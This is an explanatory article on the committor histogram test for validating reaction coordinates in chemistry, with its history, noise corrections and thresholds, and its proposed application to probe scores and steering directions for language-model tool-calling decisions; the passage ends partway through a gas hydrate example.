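# The committor histogram test, and its use on proposed coordinates of behaviour switches in neural networks

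## What the test asks of a proposed coordinate

The committor histogram test comes from physical chemistry. It checks whether a single number, computed from a system's present state, measures how far the system has come from one outcome towards another. Chemists call such a number a reaction coordinate. For a molecule that splits in two, the length of the breaking bond is the obvious choice and often a good one, but in larger systems the obvious choice can fail badly. Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, trace the test to the late 1990s, when chemists developed it on problems such as the folding of simplified model proteins.

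The procedure works for any system, atomic or not, that settles into one of two outcomes, gets there partly by chance, and can be restarted many times from the same state. A language model that writes by random sampling meets these conditions. Researchers now propose coordinates for language models as well. They read these numbers from a network's internal activity and interpret them as a leaning towards one behaviour or another.

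### Outcomes, coordinates and committors

When a liquid is cooled below its freezing point, tiny crystalline clusters form and dissolve until one of them grows and the whole sample freezes. From any arrangement of the particles, either the cluster melts away or the sample crystallises. Researchers studying this process have to define beforehand which arrangements count as liquid and which as crystal. These are the two *outcome sets*, A and B, and each contains the states that count as having settled into one behaviour. Chemists call them reactant and product basins. A state outside both sets has not yet settled, and may move towards B for a while, then turn back and end in A.

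The *committor* of a state x, written p_B(x), is the probability that the system, started from x, reaches B before it reaches A. It is 0 in A and 1 in B. In *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, Weare and Dinner (2026) define the transition states as those with p_B(x) = 1/2, and point out that this definition requires no prior knowledge of the mechanism.

Estimating a committor is simple but laborious. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016), a review of crystallisation, describes the usual method: keep the particles where they are in x, draw new random velocities, run the simulation until it enters A or B, and repeat. If n_B of m runs reach B first, the estimate is n_B/m. All m runs have to start from the same x, because the committor is a property of a single state. Pooling runs from different states gives an average of their committors, which may not match any of them.

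A *candidate coordinate*, q(x), is a single number computed from the state and proposed as a measure of progress from A to B. For the freezing liquid, the traditional candidate is the number of particles in the largest crystalline cluster. All states with the same value of q form a *level set*, just as all points at the same elevation form a contour line on a map. A level set can contain very different states, since clusters of equal size may be compact or loose and may differ in crystal structure.

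If q measures progress, its value should be enough to predict the committor, so that p_B(x) = p_B(q(x)). All states with the same value of q, which form a level set, should therefore have nearly the same committor. At q\*, the proposed boundary between heading for A and heading for B, that committor should be 1/2. *p(TP|q) peak maximization* (Peters, 2010) notes that every level set of an accurate coordinate has its own characteristic committor, though most published studies test only the one at 1/2.

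The test requires a proposed coordinate to do more than tell A from B. *Pathways to self-organization* distinguishes order parameters, which only have to discriminate between the settled outcomes, from reaction coordinates, which should also indicate what is likely to happen next. A measure of crystalline order averaged over the whole sample is a good order parameter, because a liquid and a crystal give clearly different values. But a cluster just past the critical size may raise that average so little that ordinary fluctuations hide the increase, so the average is close to useless while the outcome is still undecided.

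### An even split from each state

Suppose a chemist launches 20 runs from each of ten states with q = q\*, and 100 runs end in A and 100 in B. The coordinate appears to pass, since q\* should mark where the two outcomes are equally likely.

From each of five states, all 20 runs ended in A, and from each of the other five, all 20 ended in B. The ten committors appear to be five zeros and five ones, so their average of 1/2 describes none of the states. The level set at q\* mixes states already bound for A with states already bound for B, and something that q leaves out determines which is which. A property that affects the committor but is absent from the candidate coordinate is called a *missing variable*. Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler (2000), in *Reaction coordinates of biomolecular isomerization*, found one in a small peptide, where an angle mattered besides the two that chemists traditionally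 used.

With a good coordinate, each of the ten states would have a committor of about 1/2. Each tally would be around 10 out of 20, mostly between 6 and 14, and the total would again be roughly 100. For a state with a true committor of 1/2, all 20 runs end on the same side only about twice in a million attempts, so 20 runs per state are enough to distinguish these two cases. One run per state is not enough. If chance decides which states the chemist collects, about half the single runs would end in A and half in B whether the level set contains balanced states or a mixture of settled ones. Collecting a thousand states instead of ten would not help.

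The *committor distribution* is the distribution of the true committors over the states of one level set, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For the five-and-five mixture, μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, the largest standard deviation that a set of probabilities can have. For ten perfectly balanced states, μ is also 0.5 but σ is 0. Nobody observes the true committors, so a chemist plots the *committor histogram*, which is the histogram of their estimates. Sampling noise, such as the scatter between 6 and 14, makes this histogram wider than the committor distribution.

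Ma and Li make the same point about averages with a flat distribution. If committors on the level set take every value from 0 to 1 equally often, their mean is still 1/2, so the mean alone cannot validate a coordinate. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020) recommends using the mean as a first step, to check that it rises steadily along the coordinate and to find a tentative boundary where it crosses 1/2, and then examining the full distribution there. Current sample sizes are moderate. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026), on salt crystallising from solution, reports 20 trajectories from each of 100 configurations, or 2,000 for each concentration.

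The ten states are invented, but a small error in a coordinate can produce the same pattern in a simulation. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (2024) describes a toy landscape with one basin at x = −3 and another at x = 3. Launching 100 trajectories from each of 1,000 configurations near x = 0 gave a symmetric histogram with a single peak at 0.5. Repeating the test with a coordinate tilted by 3 degrees from the x axis gave two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. The tilted coordinate gives states inside the basins the same values as states at the transition, so the test sampled a mixture of states already settled in one basin or the other.

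### The same terms in a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The *prefix* is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. The network uses the prefix to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine draws one token at random using these probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats.

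The *sampling temperature* T controls how random the choice of each token is. A token with score z has probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. In the limit of zero temperature, sampling always picks the top-scoring token, so every completion of a prefix is identical and every committor is 0 or 1. A committor for a language model is therefore meaningful only at a stated temperature.

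A *continuation* is one randomly sampled completion of a prefix, and it corresponds to a trajectory in molecular simulation. *Resampling* means drawing many continuations from the same prefix to estimate how often each outcome follows. It corresponds to running a molecular simulation many times from the same configuration with fresh velocities.

To compute its scores, the network passes a vector of numbers for each token position through a stack of layers. These vectors are its *activations*, and each is identified by a layer and a position, for instance layer 20 at the last token of the prompt. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on such vectors to predict a label. It computes a weighted sum w·h of the components of the activation vector h, and the common logistic version converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1. A *steering direction* is a vector v that researchers add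 to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. One standard way to obtain v is to take the average activation over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not.

### A model that calls a tool or answers directly

Many language models can call tools by writing a request in a fixed format, which the surrounding software passes to a search engine, a calculator or some other program. Given a user's message and a list of tools, the model will either reply without calling a tool (outcome A) or call one (outcome B). Outcome A includes refusals and requests for more information. The candidate coordinate is a probe score at the end of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. A level set contains all the prompts with the same score, whatever their subject.

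Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes of this kind on models that write out their reasoning before they act. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the playback volume. The probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.16, and the model replies that it cannot play the song.

If the score of 0.16 is read as a committor, about 16 in 100 continuations of the prompt would call the volume tool, a claim that one reply can neither confirm nor refute. For the probe score to be the coordinate of the choice, every other prompt that scores 0.16, whatever its subject, would also have to lead to a call in about 16 of 100 continuations, and every prompt that scores 0.5 would have to lead to a call in half of its continuations. A probe trained on one recorded action per prompt would fit just as well if half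 the prompts at 0.5 always produced a call and the other half never did, for the same reason that one run per state could not reveal the mixture in the ten-state case.

### What a true coordinate buys and a false one costs

Although the committor is the ideal measure of progress, q is useful because it takes less computation and can help explain the process. Ma and Li say that estimating the committor for a single molecular configuration typically takes 50 to 100 trajectories, whereas a probe score takes one weighted sum on top of a computation that the model already performs. *Pathways to self-organization* points out that knowing a particular configuration has even odds is not enough to learn that crystallisation proceeds by the growth of a cluster, which has to be found separately. A probe score that passed the test would let an engineer read off the chance of a tool call before the first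 word of output, and would identify the quantity inside the network on which that chance depends. There is practical demand for this. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) uses a steering direction as a continuous control on how often a model calls tools, and measures the effect on cost and accuracy.

A false coordinate can look sound and still waste effort. Chemists often push a simulated molecule along a chosen coordinate to get it over a barrier it would rarely cross on its own. If the coordinate is wrong, Ma and Li explain, the actual barrier lies in a different direction from the push, and the simulation has no advantage over an ordinary one. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to assume that a score of 0.5 on a false coordinate means the model could still go either way. An engineer who assumes this will run extra checks on prompts whose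 outcome is already fixed, and a researcher who wants to watch the choice being made will pick those same prompts.

High accuracy on a related label does not show that a proposed coordinate tracks the behaviour itself. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil-first language model, describes an intermediate version that called a tool for 176 of 209 messages that needed none, including a Wikipedia search in response to "hi". A single direction in its activations separated prompts that need a tool from prompts that do not with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Subtracting that direction during generation reduced the unnecessary calls only to 126, though it preserved all 19 necessary ones. Subtracting a random direction of the same length had no effect, so the direction clearly has some influence on the behaviour. But the 0.998 score is for predicting whether a prompt needs a tool,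 and this model called tools largely regardless of need, so that score is no evidence that the direction measures the model's own choice.

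## From splitting probabilities to committor histograms, 1938 to 2000

Lars Onsager worked out a committor in 1938, sixty years before anyone used one to check a coordinate. Ma and Li trace the idea to his paper on the recombination of ions. Radiation that ionises a gas leaves pairs of opposite charges a short distance apart. The two charges attract each other while collisions with surrounding molecules push them about randomly, so they either recombine or drift apart for good. Onsager calculated the probability of each outcome from the pair's starting position.

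Without an outside electric field, a pair that starts at distance r escapes with probability exp(−r_c/r), where r_c is the distance at which the electrical attraction equals the thermal energy k_BT (Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature). A pair that starts at r_c escapes about 37% of the time, and one that starts at about 1.44 r_c escapes half the time. If A is recombination and B is escape, p_B depends only on r, because the calculation treats the surroundings as a uniform medium. The distance between the charges is therefore a perfect coordinate.

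Van Kampen extended the idea in 1978 to random processes with two stable states and called it the *splitting probability*. Pratt and Ryter later used it to define the transition state. Using it to check coordinates that others had proposed required computers fast enough to restart a simulation many times from the same state.

### Counting contacts in a folding protein

A protein is a chain that folds into one compact shape, its native structure. Researchers usually measured folding progress by counting *native contacts*, the pairs of units that touch in both the native structure and the current conformation. This count was a natural choice because it goes from almost zero in a stretched-out chain to its maximum in the folded protein.

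In *On the transition coordinate for protein folding*, Du, Pande, Grosberg and colleagues (1998) studied a short model chain that moves on a lattice. They estimated the probability that the chain, starting from a given conformation, reaches the native structure before it reaches an unfolded state with few native contacts. They called this probability the transmission coefficient, and later authors often write it p_fold. It is the committor, with the folded state as the target state B.

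Du and colleagues found that for such a short chain, this probability depends mostly on entropy, meaning how many arrangements are still open to the chain. They therefore tested two geometrical quantities, the number of native contacts and the distribution of loop lengths, where a loop is the stretch of chain between two units in contact. Neither approximated the committor well, and they concluded that neither can adequately describe the kinetics of folding.

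A count of contacts could mislead because it doesn't show which contacts have formed. A contact between units far apart along the chain closes a long loop and removes much of the chain's freedom, whereas a contact between near neighbours removes little. Two conformations with ten native contacts each may therefore differ greatly in how much of the difficult part of folding they have completed. However, one short lattice chain is not enough to establish whether a contact count fails for real proteins.

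### The original procedure

Peters (2010), in *p(TP|q) peak maximization*, credits the histogram procedure to Du and colleagues together with Geissler, Dellago and Chandler (1999), who studied ions in water. In its original form it has four steps:

1. Define the outcome sets A and B, and choose a value q\* of the candidate coordinate. This is usually the value between the basins that the system visits least often.
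2. Collect states with q(x) = q\* from a simulation at equilibrium. A stiff artificial spring holds q near q\* while everything else moves freely, and the chemist saves the positions of the atoms at intervals.
3. Remove the spring and estimate the committor of each saved state from about 100 runs, all with the same positions but with fresh random velocities.
4. Plot the estimates as a histogram.

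The positions and velocities are both drawn at random from the *Boltzmann distribution*, in which a state of energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/k_BT). The sample therefore contains states in the proportions in which the molecule would visit them. A chemist who picked the states by hand could produce almost any histogram, because a level set usually contains a few arrangements that the molecule hardly ever adopts. Each run also starts with velocities typical of the simulated temperature. In many simulations these velocities are the only source of chance, and without them every run from the same starting point would end the same way.

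Testing one value of one candidate coordinate with 100 runs from each of 100 states takes 10,000 trajectories, and each committor estimate still has a standard error of up to 0.05. Peters later worked out how to correct for this noise and use far fewer runs.

### An ion pair in molecular water

In *Kinetic pathways of ion pair dissociation in water*, Geissler, Dellago and Chandler studied a problem related to Onsager's, with individual water molecules in place of the uniform medium. The distance between the ions was again the coordinate that everyone took for granted. *Transition state theory* computes a rate from the height of the barrier, assuming that a pair which crosses the top carries on to the other side. With distance as the coordinate, it predicted that a pair in contact would last about 3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but in the simulations the pairs stayed together for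 about 20.

The gap may arise because collisions with the water often knock a pair of ions back after it crosses the top of the barrier. In that case distance is the right coordinate and the theory has only left out friction. Or the water around the ions may have to rearrange before they can part, so that a pair at the critical distance closes up again if its water is still in the old arrangement. Both explanations predict repeated crossings and a slow rate, but they imply different committors at the critical distance. If friction is the whole explanation, every state at that distance has a committor near one half, whereas if the water has to rearrange first, the committor there depends on how the water is arranged.

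To find out, they used *transition path sampling*, which Chandler's group had helped develop. The method starts from one trajectory that connects A to B, alters it at a random moment, recomputes the rest, and keeps the result if it still connects the two. It needs definitions of A and B but no coordinate. Along the dissociation pathways they obtained, the distance between the ions varied widely among the transition states, where the committor is 1/2. If distance were the right coordinate, it would have been nearly the same in all of them. Geissler and colleagues concluded that the slow rate came from free-energy barriers in the solvent that the distance does not capture, and not from random buffeting.

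Later work supports the first half of that conclusion more firmly than the second. Mullen, Shea and Peters (2014), in *Transmission Coefficients, Committors, and Solvent Coordinates in Ion-Pair Dissociation*, found that adding two solvent coordinates to the distance between sodium and chloride ions improves the committor distribution and reduces how much repeated crossings lower the rate. Some recrossing remained even when they placed the dividing line exactly where the committor is 1/2. So the distance did leave out something that matters, but a better coordinate does not remove all of the recrossing. *Committors without Descriptors* (2026) maps the same dissociation by the distance between the ions and one solvent quantity, the number of water molecules that touch both ions at once.

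### Three histograms from one mountain pass

A level set can produce three classic histogram shapes: one peak at 1/2, a flat spread from 0 to 1, or two peaks near 0 and 1. Changing only the direction of the coordinate can produce all three on the same simple landscape.

Picture two valleys, A and B, joined by a mountain pass, with height standing for energy. Let s be the distance along the route through the pass, negative on A's side and positive on B's, and let t be the distance to either side of that route. Near the top of the pass, the energy relative to the top is

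E(s, t) = −½κs² + ½κ′t²,

so the ground falls away towards the valleys and rises to the left and right. The number κ measures how sharply it falls and κ′ how sharply it rises. A particle moves over this ground by small random steps, with a tendency to go downhill. The true boundary is the line s = 0, from which the particle is equally likely to reach either valley.

For motion of this kind there is a standard formula for the committor, which Chodera and Pande (2011), in *Splitting probabilities as a test of reaction coordinate choice in single-molecule experiments*, give in general form. With valleys at s = a and s = b, and a particle that moves about equally fast everywhere,

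p_B(s) = ∫ₐˢ exp(E(u)/k_BT) du ÷ ∫ₐᵇ exp(E(u)/k_BT) du,

where E(u) is the energy along the route. For a pass high above both valleys this becomes p_B(s) = Φ(s/ℓ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ℓ = √(k_BT/κ). The length ℓ sets the width of the undecided zone. A particle at s = ℓ already has an 84% chance of ending in B, and at 2ℓ the chance is 98%.

Now suppose that a chemist proposes a coordinate q which points through the pass at an angle θ to the true route. It has clearly different values in the two valleys, and it is 0 at the pass, just as it should be. But the states with q = 0 lie on a slanting line that meets the true boundary only at the pass itself. On one side of the pass this line runs down A's slope, and on the other side it runs down B's. States sampled along it have values of s that follow a normal distribution around 0, with a standard deviation τ given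 by

(τ/ℓ)² = tan²θ ÷ (κ′/κ − tan²θ).

The ratio τ/ℓ decides the shape of the committor distribution. If τ is much smaller than ℓ, the sampled states stay inside the undecided zone and their committors form a peak at 1/2. If τ is much larger, most of them lie well down one slope or the other, and the committors pile up at 0 and 1. When the two are equal the distribution is exactly flat, because feeding a normally distributed number into its own cumulative distribution gives every value between 0 and 1 equally often. For a pass that rises to the sides as sharply as it falls to the valleys (κ′ = κ), the formulas give these figures:

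| Tilt of the coordinate | τ/ℓ | Shape | σ | Committor between 0.4 and 0.6 | Committor below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5° | 1/3 | one peak at 1/2 | 0.13 | 55% of states | almost none |
| 35.3° | 1 | flat | 0.29 | 20% | 20% |
| 43.5° | 3 | peaks at 0 and 1 | 0.42 | 7% | 67% |

The mean committor is 1/2 in every row. How much tilt it takes to flatten the histogram depends on the landscape. If the ground rises a hundred times less sharply to the sides than it falls towards the valleys, states spread far along the slanting line, and a tilt of about 4 degrees flattens the histogram. In a real molecule, the sideways direction represents everything the coordinate ignores, so the loosest ignored motions are the most likely to flatten the histogram.

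### Why a barrier along the coordinate proves little

Before the committor test, the usual evidence for a coordinate q was its free-energy profile, F(q) = −k_BT ln π(q), where π(q) is the equilibrium probability density of q. A barrier in F means that the system rarely takes values of q between those of the two basins. Any quantity that differs between the basins and is rarely intermediate will therefore show a barrier, whether or not it has anything to do with how the system moves from one basin to the other.

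In the mountain pass example, F(q) near the top is an upside-down parabola with its peak at q = 0 for all three tilts in the table. The parabola gets sharper as the coordinate gets worse. At 35.3 degrees its curvature is 3 times the curvature along the true route, and at 43.5 degrees it is about 19 times. A chemist who picked the candidate with the most clearly defined barrier top would therefore pick the worst coordinate.

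Chodera and Pande simulated a particle on a curved landscape with basins near (x, y) = (4, 1) and (1, 4). The free-energy profiles along x and y both show two wells and a clear barrier, but neither x nor y is a good coordinate by itself. The combination (x − y)/√2, which runs more directly from one basin to the other, is a good one. They established this without a committor histogram, using one trajectory of a million steps. For each coordinate, they measured how often the particle, when at a given value of the coordinate, went on to reach one end of the range before the other. They compared these frequencies with the p_B calculated from the free-energy profile alone. The two disagreed badly for x and y but agreed within statistical error for the combination.

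Chodera and Pande designed this check for laboratory experiments, where the original test is impossible because nobody can put a molecule back into exactly the same microscopic state. They applied it to a DNA hairpin held under tension between two beads, and the result cast doubt on the distance between the beads as a coordinate. Most of the discrepancy vanished when they let the rate of random motion vary with that distance. The check is weaker than a histogram because, as they warn, it compares only averages.

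Both methods address the same requirement. Peters, in a review of path sampling, writes that an accurate coordinate should have a free-energy profile consistent with how the system moves along it, and that this requirement led to committor analysis. Crystal growth is another case where the profile looks convincing but the coordinate is incomplete. Bolhuis (2008), in lecture slides, plots the committor distribution for nuclei of 243 particles and concludes that size alone is not an adequate coordinate. The slides contrast small, well-structured nuclei with big, poorly structured ones.

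### Alanine dipeptide, in vacuum and in water

Alanine dipeptide is a very small molecule with the backbone of a protein. Two angles, φ and ψ, describe how its backbone twists around the bonds on either side of the central carbon atom. Biochemists describe the shapes of whole proteins with the same pair of angles, and many simulations of the dipeptide had used them as reaction coordinates. The angles define the molecule's stable shapes, which made them look like a safe choice but is only weak evidence that they are good reaction coordinates. If the basins are defined as regions on a map of φ and ψ, the map is bound to show two basins with a barrier between them.

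Bolhuis and colleagues applied transition path sampling to the molecule in vacuum and in water. In vacuum, the molecule changes from a shape called C7eq to another called C7ax, and φ and another twist angle, θ₁, turned out to be the coordinates that determine the committor. According to Ma and Li, ψ is not one of these coordinates, although it helps define the two shapes. Nobody had expected θ₁ to matter, and Ma and Li report that why it does remained a puzzle for more than 15 years.

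In water, no set of coordinates taken from the molecule alone determined the committor for the change from C7eq to a helical shape, αR. Two copies of the dipeptide with identical bonds and angles could still be headed for different basins because the water molecules around them were arranged differently. The committor test thus showed that a solvent variable was missing, but not which one, and Chandler's group did not find it despite considerable effort.

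Ma and Dinner found the missing variable five years later, in *Automatic Method for Identifying Reaction Coordinates in Complex Systems* (2005). They used a computer to search combinations of candidate coordinates for the one that best predicted the committor, and obtained the first set shown to be sufficient to specify the transition state in water. The missing variable was a torque, the twisting force that the electric charges of the surrounding water exert around one of the bonds in the molecule's main chain.

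All the water molecules in the simulation contribute to this torque, and Ma and Dinner attribute the earlier failures to its collective, long-ranged nature. Local quantities, such as the number or orientation of the few water molecules nearest the dipeptide, capture only part of the torque, though a chemist looking for the influence of water would naturally start with them.

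## Separating coordinate error from sampling noise, 2006 to 2010

Peters and Trout (2006), in *Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization*, note that Ma and Dinner's method, which found the missing torque, needs millions of trajectories. Testing a single coordinate takes fewer, but they say that with the usual 100 or so trajectories per state, good statistics still require hundreds of states for each histogram. One of their histograms took 32,000 trajectories, each half as long as a full crossing from A to B.

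That histogram came from the *Ising model*, a lattice of spins that each point up or down. When most spins point down but conditions favour up, a cluster of up spins has to pass a critical size before the whole lattice flips, much as a crystal does in a cooled liquid. Simulating spins takes little computing time, but the same number of runs for a protein in water could take too much to be practical.

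Chemists ran so many trajectories per state to keep the sampling noise small. An estimate from N runs has a standard error of √(p_B(1 − p_B)/N), so for a state with p_B = 0.5, cutting 100 runs to 10 raises the error from 0.05 to 0.16. With ten runs per state, even a perfect coordinate gives a wide histogram, and inspecting the histogram doesn't show how much of the width comes from error in the coordinate. Peters published a method for separating the two in 2006. The noise follows a binomial distribution, so a chemist can calculate how much variance it adds to the histogram and subtract it.

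### Removing the noise from the width

Each run from a state either reaches B first or does not, and the runs are independent. The number that reach B therefore follows the binomial distribution, and the committor histogram is the committor distribution blurred by binomial noise. Peters writes this as

H(p̂) = ∫₀¹ B_N(p̂; p) P(p) dp.

Here P(p) is the committor distribution on the level set, and B_N(p̂; p) is the binomial probability of obtaining the estimate p̂ from N runs when the true committor is p. H(p̂) is the histogram that an unlimited number of states would give.

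Recovering the whole of P from a histogram with few runs per state is not possible in general, but its mean μ and standard deviation σ are easy to get. Write μ_H and σ_H for the mean and standard deviation of the histogram. An estimate is as likely to err upwards as downwards on average, so the noise leaves the mean alone:

μ = μ_H.

The variance of the histogram has two parts. One is the variance of the true committors, σ². The other is the average noise, and for a state with committor p the noise has variance p(1 − p)/N. Since the average of p² over the level set is σ² + μ², the average of p(1 − p) is μ(1 − μ) − σ². Adding the two parts gives

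σ_H² = σ² + [μ(1 − μ) − σ²]/N,

and solving for σ² gives Peters's correction:

σ² = [Nσ_H² − μ_H(1 − μ_H)]/(N − 1).

Suppose a chemist launches 10 runs from each state and finds μ_H = 0.5 and σ_H² = 0.07. The correction gives σ² = (0.7 − 0.25)/9 = 0.05, so σ is about 0.22. With a perfect coordinate, sampling noise alone would give σ_H² = 0.25/10 = 0.025. The excess variance in the histogram comes from error in the coordinate.

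Subtracting 0.025 from 0.07 gives 0.045, which is slightly too small, because 0.025 is the noise when every state has a committor of 0.5, and states with committors nearer 0 or 1 produce less. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) likewise notes that the expected error of an individual estimate is smallest for states inside the basins. Leitold, Mundy and colleagues (2020) still use the simple subtraction in *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction*. It multiplies σ by √((N − 1)/N), which makes it 5% too small at N = 10 and 0.5% too small at N = 100, but 29% too small at N = 2.

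The correction can matter even at 100 runs per state. Peters and Trout tested three coordinates for the three-dimensional Ising model: the cluster's surface area, its size (the number of spins in it), and a combination of both. The histograms had standard deviations of 0.211, 0.076 and 0.065, against 0.050 for noise alone. Correcting for noise gives σ values of about 0.206, 0.058 and 0.042. Adding surface area to size therefore removes nearly half of the variance left after the correction, although the uncorrected figures make the combination look only slightly better than size. Surface area by itself is a poor coordinate even after the correction.

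Unlike σ_H, σ does not depend on how many runs the chemist launched from each state. Two groups can therefore compare coordinates even if one launched 10 runs per state and the other 100.

### How large a σ is too large

At a proposed boundary, the mean committor μ should be 1/2. The standard deviation σ is 0 if every committor is 1/2, 1/√12 (about 0.29) if the committors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.5 if half are 0 and half are 1. Peters proposes a σ below 0.15 as a minimal standard.

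He arrived at 0.15 by modelling the committor distribution with the *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. He kept the mean at 1/2 and varied σ, and the curve begins to look like a peak when σ is below about 0.15. The threshold is therefore a judgement about shape, and a coordinate with σ = 0.16 is hardly worse than one with σ = 0.14. The following figures, calculated from the same family of curves, show more clearly what different values of σ mean.

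| Committors on the level set, with mean 1/2 | σ | σ_H at 10 runs per state | States with a committor from 0.4 to 0.6 | Two runs from one state end on different sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1/2 | 0 | 0.16 | 100% | 50% |
| At Peters's minimal standard | 0.15 | 0.21 | 47% | 45.5% |
| The worked example | 0.22 | 0.26 | 30% | 40% |
| Flat | 0.29 | 0.32 | 20% | 33% |
| Complete split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

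The standard is minimal, since more than half of the supposed transition states for a coordinate that only just meets it still have committor values outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

Leitold and colleagues fitted the same curves to a reaction in which a chloride ion replaces the chlorine atom in methyl chloride. The standard coordinate is the difference between the two carbon–chlorine distances, which is zero when the carbon atom is midway between the chlorines. They started runs from 170 configurations within 0.01 ångström of zero and got a rather flat histogram. The histogram improved clearly when they added a second quantity that measures how the surrounding water shifts electric charge within the reacting molecules. As with the dipeptide in water, the first coordinate had left out the solvent.

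A large σ can have causes other than a missing variable. Recrossing can also occur when σ is small, as the sodium chloride pair showed. Ruoff (2026) reports in *What Rate Theories Compute* that when Mullen and colleagues chose a coordinate for that system purely to predict the committor better, the distribution narrowed around 1/2, but the transmission coefficient fell from 0.29 to about 0.07. That coefficient is the true rate divided by the rate that transition state theory predicts, so the drop means that recrossing increased with the better committor coordinate.

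### Two runs, few states and negative variances

The formula for σ² divides by N − 1, so it needs at least two runs per state. With one run, every estimate is either 0 or 1, and the variance of the histogram is μ(1 − μ) whatever the true committors are, so the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero.

A second run from each state shows whether runs from the same state tend to agree, which a single run cannot show. For a state with committor p, two runs end on different sides with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of this probability over the level set is 2[μ(1 − μ) − σ²], which is the quantity in the last column of the table. On average, half of the pairs disagree if every state has even odds, and none disagree if the level set is a mixture of states that are each certain to end on one particular side. In principle, a chemist with enough states could measure σ from pairs alone.

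In small samples the estimate of σ² can be negative, even though a true variance cannot be. This only means that the histogram happened to come out narrower than expected from sampling noise alone. With a perfect coordinate it happens roughly half the time, because the estimates scatter around a true value of zero. A chemist who gets −0.003 should report it as consistent with zero and give an interval, rather than treat it as evidence that the coordinate is unusually good.

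One way to get that interval is the *bootstrap*. From a sample of 100 states, the analyst draws 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each state's runs together. The analyst calculates σ² for the new sample, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The analyst has to draw whole states because drawing individual runs would treat 1,000 runs from 100 states as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about the level set, when they come from only 100 places on it.

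For the worked example, 100 states would give an interval for σ from roughly 0.18 to 0.26, enough to show that the coordinate misses Peters's standard but does better than a flat distribution. With 20 states the interval would run from roughly 0.12 to 0.29, and the chemist could rule out neither a coordinate that meets the standard nor a flat distribution.

Peters says that the correction typically gives accurate values of μ and σ with less than a tenth of the usual number of trajectories. The worked example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the committors follow a beta distribution with σ = 0.22, and the chemist has 100 states. With 100 runs from each state, or 10,000 in all, the standard error of σ is about 0.013. With 10 runs from each, or 1,000 in all, it rises only to about 0.018. Most of the uncertainty comes from which 100 states the chemist happened to collect, and more runs from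 the same states don't reduce that part. A chemist who can run more trajectories should usually start them from new states.

Ten runs per state are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the committor distribution, but not to show its shape clearly. Two distributions with the same σ can have quite different shapes, and a narrow second peak that would stand out at 100 runs per state may disappear at 10.

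### Transition paths and the width of the distribution

While Peters was reducing the computation needed for the histogram test, Best and Hummer were looking for the coordinate with the highest peak in p(TP|q). For a coordinate q, this is the probability that the system is on a *transition path*, given the value of q. A transition path is a stretch of trajectory that leaves one basin and reaches the other without returning to the first. One long simulation that crosses the barrier many times is enough to measure p(TP|q), which is the fraction of the time spent at q that falls on transition paths.

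In 2010 Peters proved that, for *diffusive* dynamics, this amounts to looking for the narrowest committor distribution at the boundary. Dynamics are diffusive when the surroundings buffet the system so heavily that it forgets its velocity almost at once. The proof starts from a formula of Hummer's for a single state x. Follow the trajectory through x forwards until it reaches a basin, then follow it backwards in time until it reaches one. Because the system has no memory of its velocity, the two directions behave like two independent runs from x. At equilibrium each of them ends in B with probability p_B(x). The trajectory is a transition path if the two ends lie in different basins, so

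p(TP|x) = 2p_B(x)(1 − p_B(x)).

Averaging over the level set, and using the average of p(1 − p) from the noise correction, gives

p(TP|q) = 2[μ(1 − μ) − σ²].

This is exactly the probability that two runs from the same state disagree. It cannot exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when μ is 1/2 and σ is zero. *Granger Causality Analysis of Chignolin Folding*, a study of a very small protein, judges its candidate coordinates by how close the peak comes to this limit.

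Peters used the identity to calculate committor widths for proteins from the peak heights that Best and Hummer had reported. Assuming that each peak lies where μ = 1/2, he found σ = 0.23 for a three-helix bundle, a small protein made of three coiled segments, and σ = 0.12 for protein G, another small protein. These values correspond to peak heights of about 0.39 and 0.47. The coordinate for protein G meets his standard, and the one for the three-helix bundle has almost the same σ as the worked example. If μ at a peak was not quite 1/2, the true σ is somewhat smaller than Peters's figure, because the difference between μ and 1/2 also lowers the peak.

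A coordinate with a peak of 0.39 fails and one with a peak of 0.47 passes, though the gap looks modest. Even a flat committor distribution gives a peak of 1/3. When the peak is at 80% of its theoretical limit, σ is still 0.22, though a reader who sees only the peak may think the coordinate is nearly right.

The formula does not apply to systems that keep their velocity for long. Peters and Trout note that p(TP|x) for a transition state approaches 1 instead of 1/2 in the limit where a system that crosses the boundary keeps going. The correction for binomial noise does not have this restriction, because it requires only independent runs from each state.

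### A coordinate that is right only at the boundary

The peak of p(TP|q) and a committor histogram at q\* each test a coordinate at only one value. Peters argues that this is not enough, with an example from earlier work on gas hydrates, ice-like solids in which water molecules form cages around gas molecules. *Path Sampling Calculation of Methane Diffusivity in Natural Gas Hydrates* (Peters, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2008) estimated how fast methane spreads through such a crystal as its molecules hop from occupied cages into vacant ones.

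The methane can pause in a shallow, stable intermediate partway between the two cages. The landscape is symmetric about a plane through this intermediate. Every state on the plane has a committor of 1/2, because reflection across the plane swaps the two cages but leaves the state unchanged. Any coordinate whose middle level set is this plane will pass a committor test there with σ = 0.

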